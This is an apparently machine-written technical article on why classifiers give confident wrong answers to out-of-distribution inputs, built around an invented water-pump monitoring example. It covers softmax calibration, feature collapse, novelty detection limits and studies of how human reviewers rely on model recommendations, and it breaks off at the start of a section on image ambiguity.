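# Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs: why a model's confidence can mislead, and whether uncertainty displays and comparison cases help reviewers catch them

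## What a model's confidence says, and what a reviewer needs to know

A confident error is a wrong answer that a machine-learning model gives with high confidence. Confidence is the model's estimate, shown as a number or label, of how likely its answer is to be right. Many organisations use models to recommend actions and have a person, the reviewer, accept or reject each recommendation. Confident errors are hard for reviewers to catch because high confidence looks like a reason not to check. They are a particular concern with novel inputs (also known as out-of-distribution inputs), which are cases unlike those in the model's training data. A model may classify such a case as normal, report near-certainty and recommend carrying on. Machine-learning researchers try to build models that give low confidence to answers that are likely to be wrong. Researchers in human–computer interaction vary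 the information shown beside a recommendation and count how often people reject wrong recommendations.

### An invented example: the pump

In this invented example, a model monitors a pump in a water treatment plant. Every few minutes it receives a reading of the pump's vibration, pressure and temperature, and recommends "continue" or "stop". Engineers trained it on several years of records, including the common failures. Over some weeks it outputs "continue, 97%" for 1,000 readings. The pump is running normally in 970 of them. In the other 30, a seal is failing in a way that never occurred in the training records, and the right recommendation was "stop".

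Across the whole batch of 1,000 readings, the model was right 970 times, which exactly matches the 97% confidence it gave, but it was wrong on all 30 readings with a fault.

The works also has a safety rule that sends any recommendation below 90% confidence to an operator. None of the 1,000 falls below 90%, so the operator sees none of the 30 faults. Raising the threshold to 98% would send the operator all 1,000. No threshold can separate the faults from the normal readings, because the model gives both the same confidence.

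### Where the 97% comes from

Most classifiers produce their confidence with a formula called softmax. The network computes a raw score for each possible answer, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zₖ is the raw score for answer k, and T is the temperature, which is 1 in the ordinary version. If the pump model scores "continue" at 3.5 and "stop" at 0, the exponentials are about 33.1 and 1, so its confidence in "continue" is 33.1 / 34.1, or about 97%. Scores of 103.5 and 100 would give the same result because only the difference between the scores matters.

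The formula divides all the probability among the available answers and leaves none for "this is unlike anything in the records". The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describes this as the closed set assumption, under which a model trained on cats and dogs works as if no other classes existed. Raising T to 2 would lower the pump's 97% to 85%, but it would do the same for all 1,000 readings, so the 90% rule would send every one of them to the operator. Networks can also extrapolate to a large difference in scores far from their training data, and softmax turns that difference into near-certainty.

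A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy over many cases. Of the answers it gives with 97% confidence, 97% are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) illustrates this with weather forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 70–80% chance of rain on 50 days, rain on 38 of them would be about right, but rain on only 20 would mean the percentages are unreliable.

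The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N the total. All the pump readings fall into one bin, where the gap is |0.97 − 0.97|, so the ECE is zero. Two opposite errors cancel to produce that zero. On the 970 normal readings the confidence was 3 points too low, which adds up to 970 × 0.03 = 29.1. On the 30 faults it was 97 points too high, and 30 × 0.97 is also 29.1.

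*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that binning can hide opposite errors in this way. Finer bins would not help with the pump, since every reading has the same score. The problem is worse because pumps are mostly healthy. According to *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026), a model that is usually right can get a deceptively low ECE by giving high confidence to everything.

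One might ask for calibration within groups as well as overall, which *MCGrad* (2025) and related work call multicalibration. In a medical example from Bellotti and Zhao, a doctor wants lists of possible diagnoses that contain the true disease 90% of the time. The lists do so for 89.5% of patients overall, but for 94% of the men and only 85% of the women. Calibrating separately for men and women fixes this, but only for groups that somebody has named beforehand. Bellotti and Zhao cite a proof that no method can guarantee the same for subgroups in general from a finite sample. The engineers at the waterworks could not have named a group for the new seal failure, because they had no record of such a failure.

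### Two kinds of uncertainty, and perhaps a third

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the case itself, and epistemic uncertainty from the model's lack of knowledge. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces the words to the Latin for dice and the Greek for knowledge. Two experienced engineers would disagree about a pump reading on the border between ordinary wear and early damage. That uncertainty is aleatoric, and more records of the same sort would not settle it. The model's uncertainty about the new seal failure is epistemic, and a few dozen labelled examples might be enough to teach the model about it.

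A single confidence figure combines uncertainty from limited training data with uncertainty from ambiguous input. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant review that reads "The waiter was efficient, I suppose." A model might put the chance that this is praise at 60% because it met few such hedged phrases in training, or because the sentence is ambivalent. More training data would help in the first case. In the second, the paper recommends passing the sentence to a person or telling the user that it is ambiguous.

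The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is less settled than these examples suggest. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) shows that researchers have used "epistemic uncertainty" for quantities based on density, on information and on variance. It also describes as misleading the claim that epistemic uncertainty rises with distance from the training data while aleatoric uncertainty does not. A display labelled "epistemic uncertainty" is therefore not guaranteed to warn reviewers about unfamiliar inputs.

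*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) adds ontological uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the model has the right variables and categories. If the failing seal leaves no trace in vibration, pressure or temperature, more records of those three will not reveal it.

### Three questions about one recommendation

An operator who sees "continue, 97%" might ask how sure the model is of its answer, how unusual this case is, or what happened in similar cases. A different aid addresses each question.

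A confidence display shows only how strongly the model favours one answer over another, such as "continue" over "stop" for the pump.

To learn how unusual a case is, the operator needs a novelty score, which measures how far an input lies from the training data and is separate from the model's confidence in its answer. A warning appears when the score passes some threshold. In Bellotti and Zhao's example, a two-metre-tall horse counts as typical and a five-metre-tall mouse as unusual. A warning on the 30 faulty readings would bring them to the operator's attention however confident the model was.

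However, some inputs are more novel than others. Valdenegro-Toro distinguishes far cases, which are easy to detect, from near ones, which lie close to the edge of the training data and are easily mistaken for ordinary inputs. Training data can also have gaps in the middle, such as a missing breed in a collection of dog photographs.

Low uncertainty also does not prove that a case is familiar. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and then tested it on pictures of clothes. In about 97% of random pairs of one digit and one garment, the garment had the higher uncertainty. But some garments still received very low uncertainty, even though the network could not label them correctly.

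Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, think the scores used to detect unfamiliar inputs are not just imperfect but measure the wrong things. A model's uncertainty is about which of its known labels fits, and distance in its internal features reflects how atypical the input is for that model. Neither measures whether the case comes from a different source than the training data. A cat–dog classifier, for example, may confidently mislabel an airplane that happens to have the features it uses to tell cats from dogs. In one test, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A standard distance score got 0.537 at separating the dogs from the familiar classes, where 0.5 is chance. So although a warning can be useful, the lack of one is weak evidence that a case is ordinary.

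Two aids show reviewers what happened in similar cases. One is the model's record on those cases, such as "right in 61 of 80 readings in this vibration range". The other is a comparison case, or nearest precedent, which is a past case with a known outcome, shown because it resembles the present one. Software often finds it by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent inputs internally.

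Both aids are limited with the new seal failure because the archive holds no example of it. The nearest precedents may be normal readings, which would support "continue". An operator might still notice that the closest match is a poor one and become suspicious, whereas a 97% confidence score on its own would not show the poor match.

All of this depends on the information reaching someone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists as preconditions that cues are accessible, observable and timely, and that the person is able to notice them. The 90% rule at the waterworks fails to meet these preconditions, however skilled the operator is.

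### Four outcomes of review

A recommendation is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or rejects it.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | Correct acceptance: a healthy pump keeps running | Underreliance: a healthy pump stops for nothing |
| Recommendation is wrong | Overreliance: a failing pump keeps running | Correct rejection: the operator catches the fault |

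Appropriate reliance means accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on the subject. Sixteen reported the accuracy of the final decisions, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether people were accepting wrong recommendations (overreliance) or rejecting right ones (underreliance). Thirteen measured overreliance and only eight measured underreliance.

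The table leaves out what the reviewer would have decided alone. An operator who already believed the pump was healthy and accepts a wrong "continue" may not be relying on the model, so *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats simple agreement as only an approximate measure of reliance. Some experimenters record a person's first judgement before showing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts overreliance only when someone starts with the right answer and gives it up for wrong advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) used a similar method to study people and AI systems answering questions together. It found that teams missed 3.9% of the chances to be helped and were misled in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first.

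### Why both mistakes count

If an aid makes the operator so wary that they reject everything, they catch all 30 faults but also stop a healthy pump 970 times. The aid looks like a complete success if only the catches are reported. For this reason, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) concludes that a test scoring only those catches "rewards suspicion".

Suppose that with a better aid, the operator rejects 24 of the 30 faulty recommendations and 60 of the 970 sound ones. The operator then makes 66 mistakes in 1,000, compared with 30 for an operator who accepts everything, so accuracy falls from 97% to 93.4%. The aid is still worth having if a missed fault does more than two and a half times as much harm as a needless stop, because it prevents 24 missed faults and adds 60 needless stops.

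Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise, separates how well a reviewer can tell good from bad from how ready the reviewer is to reject. With H for the share of wrong recommendations rejected, FA for the share of right ones rejected, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, the two quantities are:

sensitivity d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA)

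criterion c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(FA)]

For the operator above, H is 0.80, FA is 0.062 and d′ is about 2.4. An operator with the same d′ who stops pumps more readily could catch 28 faults instead of 24, but would also make about 184 needless stops instead of 60. Only c differs, at −0.31 instead of 0.35, so the second operator is no better at telling a failing pump from a healthy one.

Experiments have found shifts of this sort in both directions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used language models as the reviewers, so their result does not carry over directly to people. Five models judged restaurant recommendations, some with planted errors. Each recommendation came with an account of how an assistant had supposedly checked its work. The models caught at least 99% of the errors on average, whatever the account. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the share of correct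 recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that human participants shifted towards accepting an AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. The advice was right on 75% of trials, and the study did not score errors on novel inputs separately. Between two of the displays it compared, acceptance of right advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, while rejection of wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. Richer displays did not help people tell right advice from wrong. The share of trials handled appropriately still rose, from about 62% to 67% on those figures, because most of the advice was right and people accepted more of it.

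## Theory: how a model can be certain about something it has never seen

The model gives the 30 faulty readings the same 97% confidence as the normal ones, so the operator at the waterworks can't use confidence to tell them apart, however it is displayed. There are two theoretical explanations for high confidence on a novel input. In extrapolation, the input lies far outside the training data, and the network's scores keep growing with distance from that data, which produces high confidence. In collapse, the network gives a novel input the same embedding as a familiar one, and so the same confidence. Collapse better explains why an unfamiliar case passes as normal.

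### Extrapolation: confidence along a ray

Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network made of ReLUs and weighted sums is piecewise linear. It divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region the raw scores follow one linear formula:

f(x) = Vx + b

Here x is the list of readings, V is a table of weights with one row for each answer, and b is a list of constants. V and b differ from region to region.

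Now multiply x by a larger and larger number t. The points tx form a ray, a straight line running outwards from the origin. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that every such ray eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the gap between the scores for answers j and k is

t (vⱼ − vₖ)·x + (bⱼ − bₖ)

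where vⱼ and vₖ are the rows of V for the two answers. The second term is constant and the first grows in proportion to t. The gap therefore grows without limit, and softmax turns an unlimited gap into a confidence of 1.

Their theorem requires only that V have no two identical rows in any region. Then, for almost any input x and any ε > 0, multiplying x by some factor α makes the network give one answer a confidence of at least 1 − ε, and this confidence tends to 1 as α grows. The exceptions are the rare directions in which the leading scores rise at exactly the same rate. Two identical rows would keep two scores a fixed distance apart across a whole region, which Hein and colleagues think is hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. The theorem also covers convolutional and residual networks if their activations are piecewise linear.

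Suppose the pump model scores "continue" at a and "stop" at −a, a gap of 2a. Its confidence in "continue" is

1 / (1 + exp(−2a))

If a is 1 at the edge of the training data, the model's confidence there is 88%. If a then grows in proportion to distance, confidence rises to 98% for a reading twice as far out (a = 2) and 99.995% for one five times as far out (a = 5), even though the training data has no records from either place.

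Some classifiers instead become less certain as inputs get further from the training data. In a radial basis function network, each score is a sum of bumps centred on the training points, and the bumps fade with distance. Far from the data, all the scores approach zero, so softmax gives each of K answers a probability close to 1/K. For the pump, that would be 50%.

Many modern networks use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and so differ from the ones in the theorem. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exactness at Inference* that the result does not automatically carry over to GELU networks. The one they measured diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens to zero on the other.

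Layer normalisation, a common operation that rescales the numbers inside a network to a standard size, makes a bigger difference. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied infinitely wide networks trained by gradient descent to predict a quantity. Without layer normalisation, some training sets lead to predictions that grow without bound. With one such layer anywhere in the network, the expected prediction stays bounded for every input. The proof depends on the training process, because a single bound may not cover all the other parameter settings that fit the data equally well.

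Layer normalisation prevents confidence from climbing all the way to 1 by bounding the scores, but bounded scores can still produce high confidence. A gap of 10 between two scores is enough for 99.995% confidence.

### Collapse: a new fault with a normal embedding

Suppose the failing seal leaks, and pressure drops from 5.0 to 3.5 bar while vibration and temperature stay normal. Every failure in the training records involved extra vibration or heat, and pressure was always close to 5 bar. Pressure therefore didn't help distinguish "continue" from "stop", so training produced an embedding that contains only vibration and temperature.

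| | Vibration (mm/s) | Pressure (bar) | Temperature (°C) | Embedding | Scores (continue, stop) | Confidence in "continue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pump | 1.0 | 5.0 | 40 | (1.0, 40) | 3.5, 0 | 97% |
| Leaking seal | 1.0 | 3.5 | 40 | (1.0, 40) | 3.5, 0 | 97% |

The sensors recorded the fault, but the embedding does not contain it. The layer that computes the scores uses only the embedding, so it must give both readings the same scores.

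A network can map an unfamiliar input to the same place as familiar ones, which researchers call feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two clusters of points on a plane, one for each class, and a grid of unrelated points around them. A network that learned to separate the clusters squeezed the whole plane onto a line, and one of the unrelated points ended up on top of one of the classes.

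Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, offer a proof that training leads to this when all the data come from one domain, such as X-rays. They model training as the minimisation of

L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

where x is the input, z the embedding and y the label. I stands for mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The first term makes it costly to keep information about the input, and the second rewards keeping whatever predicts the label. Knowing that an image is an X-ray does not help to identify the disease if every training image is an X-ray. Keeping that fact has a cost and no benefit, so the best embedding contains no trace of it. "Pressure is near 5 bar" plays the same part in the pump records.

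The proof assumes that the features that identify the domain are independent of those that identify the class, and that training compresses the input as far as it can. Real training may compress less, so a real pump model might still depend slightly on pressure. Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, to argue that detection would still be unreliable if that dependence were small.

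Related work on the geometry of embeddings suggests the same thing. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites earlier findings that, in deep classifiers, the variation within each class tends to vanish by the end of training, and the centres of C classes spread over only C − 1 dimensions. With two classes, such as "continue" and "stop", the embeddings are reduced to nearly two points on a line. The paper describes a particularly severe form of this collapse when the training data come from a single domain.

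Some of the lost information cannot be recovered. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the embeddings of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. On the harder image sets, it still could not fully separate the two. Novelty scores computed from a collapsed embedding fail for the same reason. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that if a novel input is mapped to the same point as a familiar one, both are the same distance from each class centre. In a search for similar past cases, the familiar input would look like a perfect match.

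Extrapolation does not explain the failing seal well. It requires a reading far outside the usual range, which a simple alarm limit on each sensor would catch. It also makes the model certain of whichever answer scores highest along that ray, which could just as well be "stop". Under collapse, a reading with ordinary numbers gets the same answer and confidence as one from a healthy pump.

### Why confidence often falls on novel data anyway

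In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) set out to explain why softmax confidence detects novel inputs moderately well on image benchmarks, even though these mechanisms alone would make it useless for that purpose. They measured the chance that a random novel image gets a more uncertain score than a random familiar one, where guessing would give 50%. Plain softmax confidence scored between 75% and 99%, and methods designed to capture uncertainty typically added only 1 to 5 points.

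Their explanation starts from the way the last layer computes a score. For answer i,

scoreᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖ ‖z‖ cos θᵢ

where z is the embedding, wᵢ is the answer's weight vector and θᵢ is the angle between them. Confidence is high when the embedding is long and points along one of the weight vectors. A deep network filters its input for the features that distinguish the known classes. A picture of a shoe contains few of the strokes that distinguish handwritten digits, so its embedding tends to be short, or to combine features in an unusual way.

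The arrangement of the weight vectors also matters. Training tends to spread them evenly, which leaves plenty of room between the classes for unfamiliar embeddings. When Pearce and colleagues forced the vectors into uneven arrangements, a digit classifier still got about 99% of digits right, but its score for detecting pictures of clothes fell from about 99% to between 70% and 74%.

They also tested the filtering idea on black-and-white digits of 9 by 9 pixels. They fed a trained network about 100 million random patterns and looked at the ones that got the highest confidence. These were noisy, but all had features that resembled digits.

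On this view, the familiar two-dimensional pictures of confidence growing with distance are misleading, because a model with only two input numbers has hardly anything to filter, and the easiest way to make an outlier is to magnify a training point. Magnification is a less obvious danger for images, text and audio because their ranges are limited.

This is a good argument against expecting high confidence on every unfamiliar input, but a weaker one against collapse. Pearce and colleagues estimated that 7.4 points of softmax's shortfall from a perfect score came from overlap between familiar and novel embeddings, and 4.2 from extrapolation. The 7.4 is what remained after they fitted a density model to the embeddings, so it includes any weakness in that model. The 4.2 also includes some confusion between novelty and ordinary ambiguity. In networks pretrained on a large, varied image collection,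 both figures were close to zero.

All of these tests used unrelated image collections as the novel data, and according to the paper, softmax confidence may work less well on other kinds. A new fault in the same pump is much closer to the training data, and a network with three sensor readings has little to filter. Filtering also contributes to collapse. It lowers confidence when the class features are missing, but a leaking pump with normal vibration and temperature has all the features of a healthy one.

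The score used in these tests also measures ranking, and Pearce and colleagues make no claim about calibration. If familiar inputs usually get 99.9% confidence and novel ones get 98%, the ranking is excellent, but the waterworks' 90% rule would still send none of the novel readings to the operator.

### Why rescaling cannot repair it

Engineers often correct overconfidence by dividing every score gap by a softmax temperature T, chosen so that confidence best matches accuracy on a set of familiar cases. Along a ray, confidence still approaches 100%, but farther out. With T = 2, the reading five times as far out still gets 99.3% confidence, and one ten times as far out gets 99.995%. Hein and colleagues note that rejecting low-confidence answers does not help either, since these answers have high confidence.

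Under collapse, rescaling changes the model's confidence on the normal and leaking readings by the same amount. The familiar cases also give no reason to change T, because they include no leaking seals.

### What the repairs assume

Hein and colleagues propose training on batches that are half real images and half random noise, with a penalty for confidence on the noise. A stronger version penalises the highest confidence found near each noise image. The method requires the designer to specify inputs that are certainly not real cases and that cover the places where novel cases will appear. With three sensors this might work, since random combinations would include low pressure with normal vibration and so force the network to use pressure. An image has too many pixels for noise to cover every possibility.

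Other researchers replace the noise with real images of things outside the network's categories. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". The extra category worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice. In a separate test, training a network to be unsure about images from outside its categories reduced its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.

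Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, add a "none of these" answer whose score grows with the square of the embedding:

s = w·z² + c

The square applies to each number in the embedding z, and all the weights in w are positive. Ordinary scores grow only in proportion to z, so the extra score eventually overtakes them. Suppose the embedding is a single number t, with scores of t for "continue", −t for "stop" and 0.1t² − 3 for "none of these". At t = 5, the confidence in "continue" is still 99.6%. "None of these" scores highest only when t passes about 12.4.

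Rashid and colleagues prove that with this term, confidence in the original answers cannot tend to 1 along a ray. For ReLU networks, under a condition much like that of Hein's theorem, "none of these" ends up as the top answer in almost every direction. There is no such guarantee closer to the data, and training relies on examples of novel inputs. Since the extra score depends only on the embedding, it would also be the same for the normal pump and the leaking one.

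Distance-aware models tackle collapse more directly. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, start from the fact that no amount of familiar data can reveal the right answers elsewhere. They look for the forecast that does best in the worst case, and find that it blends the model's own probabilities with an even split:

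p(y | x) = p(y | x, familiar) · P(familiar) + (1/K) · P(novel)

For a pump reading with a 20% chance of being familiar, the model's 97% confidence would become 0.2 × 0.97 + 0.8 × 0.5, or about 59%. The 90% rule would then send the reading to the operator.

The hard part is estimating P(familiar). Liu and colleagues replace the network's last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training points. They also restrict the earlier layers so that distances between embeddings roughly follow distances between inputs. van Amersfoort and colleagues write the requirement as

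L₁ d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ d(x, x′)

where h(x) is the embedding of x, d is the distance between two inputs, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower limit prevents collapse, because two different readings can no longer share an embedding. In one of their tests, a Gaussian process on an unrestricted network separated photographs of objects from pictures of house numbers no better than chance, scoring 0.498. With a restricted network the score was 0.959, although the two versions also used different architectures.

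All of this assumes that d measures differences that matter. If the engineers enter pressure in bar and temperature in degrees without rescaling, the leak moves the reading by 1.5 units, while a warm afternoon may move it by 5. The model would then treat the warm afternoon as more unusual than the leak.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues found another weakness in the version of the Gaussian process that Liu and colleagues use. When they trained it on data with a gap in the middle, its uncertainty in the gap was wide with 1,000 points but narrow with a million, even though the gap was still empty. They propose a different approximation that avoids this. A more recent review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), still ranks the original method among the strongest that use a single network.

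An ensemble trains several networks and averages their answers, assuming they will disagree where they lack data. Liu and colleagues point out that if every network is confident far from the data, the average is too. Collapse has the same effect if every network learns to ignore pressure. Li and colleagues add that more data worsens the problem. As familiar examples accumulate, the range of models that fit them narrows, so the networks disagree less even though novel inputs are as possible as before.

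A question can be far from the training data and still be answerable from it. Rocha and colleagues tested models on an artificial wave pattern that follows an exact formula. A model that recovered the formula could answer 56.3% of the distant questions from the training data alone. Distance-based measures rated those questions the most uncertain, and ensembles gave confident wrong answers to them.

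Yang and colleagues leave the classifier as it is and add a second embedding from a network trained on many kinds of images. An input far from the training data in this second embedding counts as novel, and a detector based on the classifier's own embedding checks the rest. The method assumes that the broader network kept the features that the classifier dropped. Training the broader network further on the narrow task tends to remove them. Without that further training, the broader network was excellent at spotting images from another domain but poor at spotting new classes within the same domain, and a new pump fault is such a class.

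### Limits on learning to detect novelty

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) conclude in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm". They studied when an algorithm that learns only from familiar cases is guaranteed to approach the best possible detector of novel ones as its training data grow. There is no guarantee if familiar and novel cases may overlap. For standard fully connected networks, there is no guarantee even when they never overlap, unless the number of possible inputs is finite.

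In the pump example, 3.5 bar with normal vibration could be a harmless state that has not come up yet, or it could mean a failing seal. The training records are the same in either case, so a detector that learns only from them gives the same answer in both and will be wrong in one.

Further assumptions can rule out enough of these worlds to make detection learnable. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, confirm that a lack of overlap is not enough in general, but prove that detection is learnable if novel cases always lie at least some known distance τ from familiar ones. The detector can then accept any reading within τ of a recorded one and flag the rest. If familiar and novel cases don't overlap, detection is also learnable when the probabilities of either kind change smoothly from place to place. The amount of data needed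 may be impossible to state in advance, unless the familiar cases also fit within a region of known size.

These are positive results, but they depend on facts that an engineer cannot confirm from the training data. The engineer would have to know that no fault ever produces readings within τ of normal. The detector's representation must also preserve this separation. The embedding does not preserve it for the two pump readings, which differ by 1.5 bar at the sensors but map to the same point.

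Another approach is to model how probable each input is among familiar cases and flag the improbable ones. Li and colleagues give a simple example of how this can go wrong. Familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0, novel ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The correct model of the familiar values flags anything far from 0 in either direction, and it ranks a random novel value as stranger than a random familiar one about 86% of the time. A plainly wrong model, centred far to the left of 0, treats larger values as stranger and does so about 92% of the time. Someone would have to know that the novel values lie to the right to have a reason to prefer the wrong model.

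Unlabeled data collected after deployment may not show whether normal cases have drifted or novel cases have arrived. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that the two can produce exactly the same data when the novel cases look like unusual normal ones. If pressure readings at the waterworks sink over a few months, the cause could be heavier demand for water or a series of leaking seals, and someone has to inspect some pumps to find out which. A detector that adapts to the new readings may learn to treat the leaks as normal.

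### What a theorem about far-away points leaves open

Hein's theorem proves that a ReLU network has confidently classified inputs far out in almost every direction, and that rescaling its scores cannot remove them all. The theorem does not give the distance at which confidence becomes high, or the chance that a real input lies that far out. A network whose scores grow slowly might become highly confident only at a pressure of several thousand bar, which no gauge at the waterworks could report.

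Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed maximum and cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Pearce and colleagues question whether a brighter picture of a digit should count as novel. Still, a robot's camera or a broken sensor may produce values well beyond anything in training, and the theorem is a fair warning about such inputs.

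The same caution applies to guarantees that a model behaves well far from its training data. Rashid's proof applies as that distance grows without limit, but a pressure of 3.5 bar is well within the gauge's range. A model's confidence in such a reading depends on which features it kept in training, and engineers can determine that confidence only by testing the model on similar readings.

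## Tests of models: how confidence behaves on unfamiliar inputs

In 2019 Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues published a large early test, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained classifiers on clean data and tested them on data altered in steps, for example by rotating handwritten digits or blurring photographs. As the alterations grew, accuracy fell and confidence did not fall enough to match, so calibration got worse. Choosing a softmax temperature on clean data gave good calibration there but helped much less on heavily altered data. Ensembles generally performed best on the altered data.

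Ovadia's alterations affected a whole batch of inputs at once, but the waterworks' 30 faulty readings are mixed in with 970 normal ones. Some recent tests come closer to that situation.

### Network attacks missing from the training data

Tao and Jiang (2026), in *PAIRAUDIT*, studied intrusion detectors, which label records of network activity as benign or as attacks. They trained a detector on data that left out one type of attack, then included that type in the test. On familiar records the detectors were right about 94% to 99.7% of the time, but they confidently labelled many of the unseen attacks benign.

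Security staff can check only a fraction of the records, which Tao and Jiang set at 10%. A common policy is to check the least confident predictions first. If a detector calls an unseen attack benign with 99% confidence, that record goes near the end of the queue, and staff don't get to it.

The PairAudit method looks for suspicious predictions by comparing the detector's prediction for each record with the average prediction for its neighbours, the records connected to it. Depending on the data, two records are connected if they share something such as a network address, or if their measurements are similar. A prediction of 98% benign may look odd if the neighbours average 80% attack.

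Some disagreement is normal, however. A legitimate shared server may connect to many infected devices and still be benign. PairAudit therefore learns several familiar patterns for each class and uses the record's own features to decide which patterns to expect. Its score is

surprise = −log Σ_b w_b(x) φ_b(z)

where z is the pair of predictions, x is the record's features, φ_b is a bell-shaped density for familiar pattern b, and w_b(x) is the weight that the features give to that pattern. The density comes from the patterns for the class that the detector predicted. None of this requires examples of novel attacks.

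PairAudit then tests whether to replace up to a third of the queue with surprising records from outside it. It pairs each new record with one it would remove, and reviewers label both records in a random sample of pairs. A pair counts for the swap if the detector was wrong only about the new record, and against it if the detector was wrong only about the other record. PairAudit makes the swap once the estimated probability that the remaining new records will yield more corrections than the records they would replace reaches 95%. In the first task below, this test took about 144 labels, which counted towards the budget of 2,531.

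The table gives the average number of detector errors each policy corrected. "Energy" ranks records by the overall size of the raw scores, which softmax discards. The distance method, Trust Score, compares a record's distance from training examples of the predicted class with its distance from those of the other class. It uses input features, not embeddings, to measure distance.

| Data and unseen attack | Records reviewed | Least confident first | Energy | Distance | PairAudit |
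|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW, Fuzzers | 2,531 | 225 | 188 | 201 | 328 |
| CICIDS, Hulk | 2,712 | 1,098 | 827 | 1,984 | 1,887 |
| X-IIoTID, RDOS | 1,419 | 440 | 428 | 399 | 781 |
| TON, XSS | 1,141 | 383 | 410 | 550 | 463 |

PairAudit corrected 21% to 77% more errors than the least-confident-first policy. The gains came from unseen attacks, and it corrected slightly fewer errors on familiar records. This tradeoff was largest on X-IIoTID, where PairAudit corrected 461 more errors on unseen attacks and 121 fewer on familiar records. The distance method did better overall than plain confidence on two tasks and worse on the other two.

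The connections between records explain less of this gain than the method's design might suggest. When Tao and Jiang removed the neighbours' predictions from the score, the gain on TON turned into a loss, but the gain hardly changed on UNSW and CICIDS and rose slightly on X-IIoTID. The detectors still used the connections, so this test removed only part of their influence. PairAudit also prioritised records that the detector had labelled benign, which helps when the aim is to find hidden attacks. When Tao and Jiang gave the confidence-based queue the same priority on two tasks, PairAudit still corrected more errors.

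They also tried a case where the swap was a bad idea. A classifier sorted researchers in a physics co-authorship network by field, and one field was missing from its training data. The least-confident-first queue worked very well here, with errors in 1,120 of the 1,282 cases reviewed. After 66 labels, PairAudit rejected the swap it had proposed, and the check resulted in 23 fewer corrections. Adopting the swap without a check would have resulted in 257 fewer. On UNSW, by contrast, only 9% of the least confident records were errors. How well low confidence identifies errors can therefore vary with the kind of novel input.

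Tao and Jiang chose their tasks retrospectively, and the labels came from the data sets, so the simulated reviewers never made a mistake. A real analyst might look at a disguised attack that the detector classified as benign and make the same error.

### Images that people disagree about

In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) tested whether models are uncertain about the images that people label differently. They trained eight vision models from three families on two image collections. FER+ contains photographs of faces, each labelled with an emotion by up to ten people. CIFAR-10H contains small pictures of animals and vehicles, and 51 people labelled each test image.

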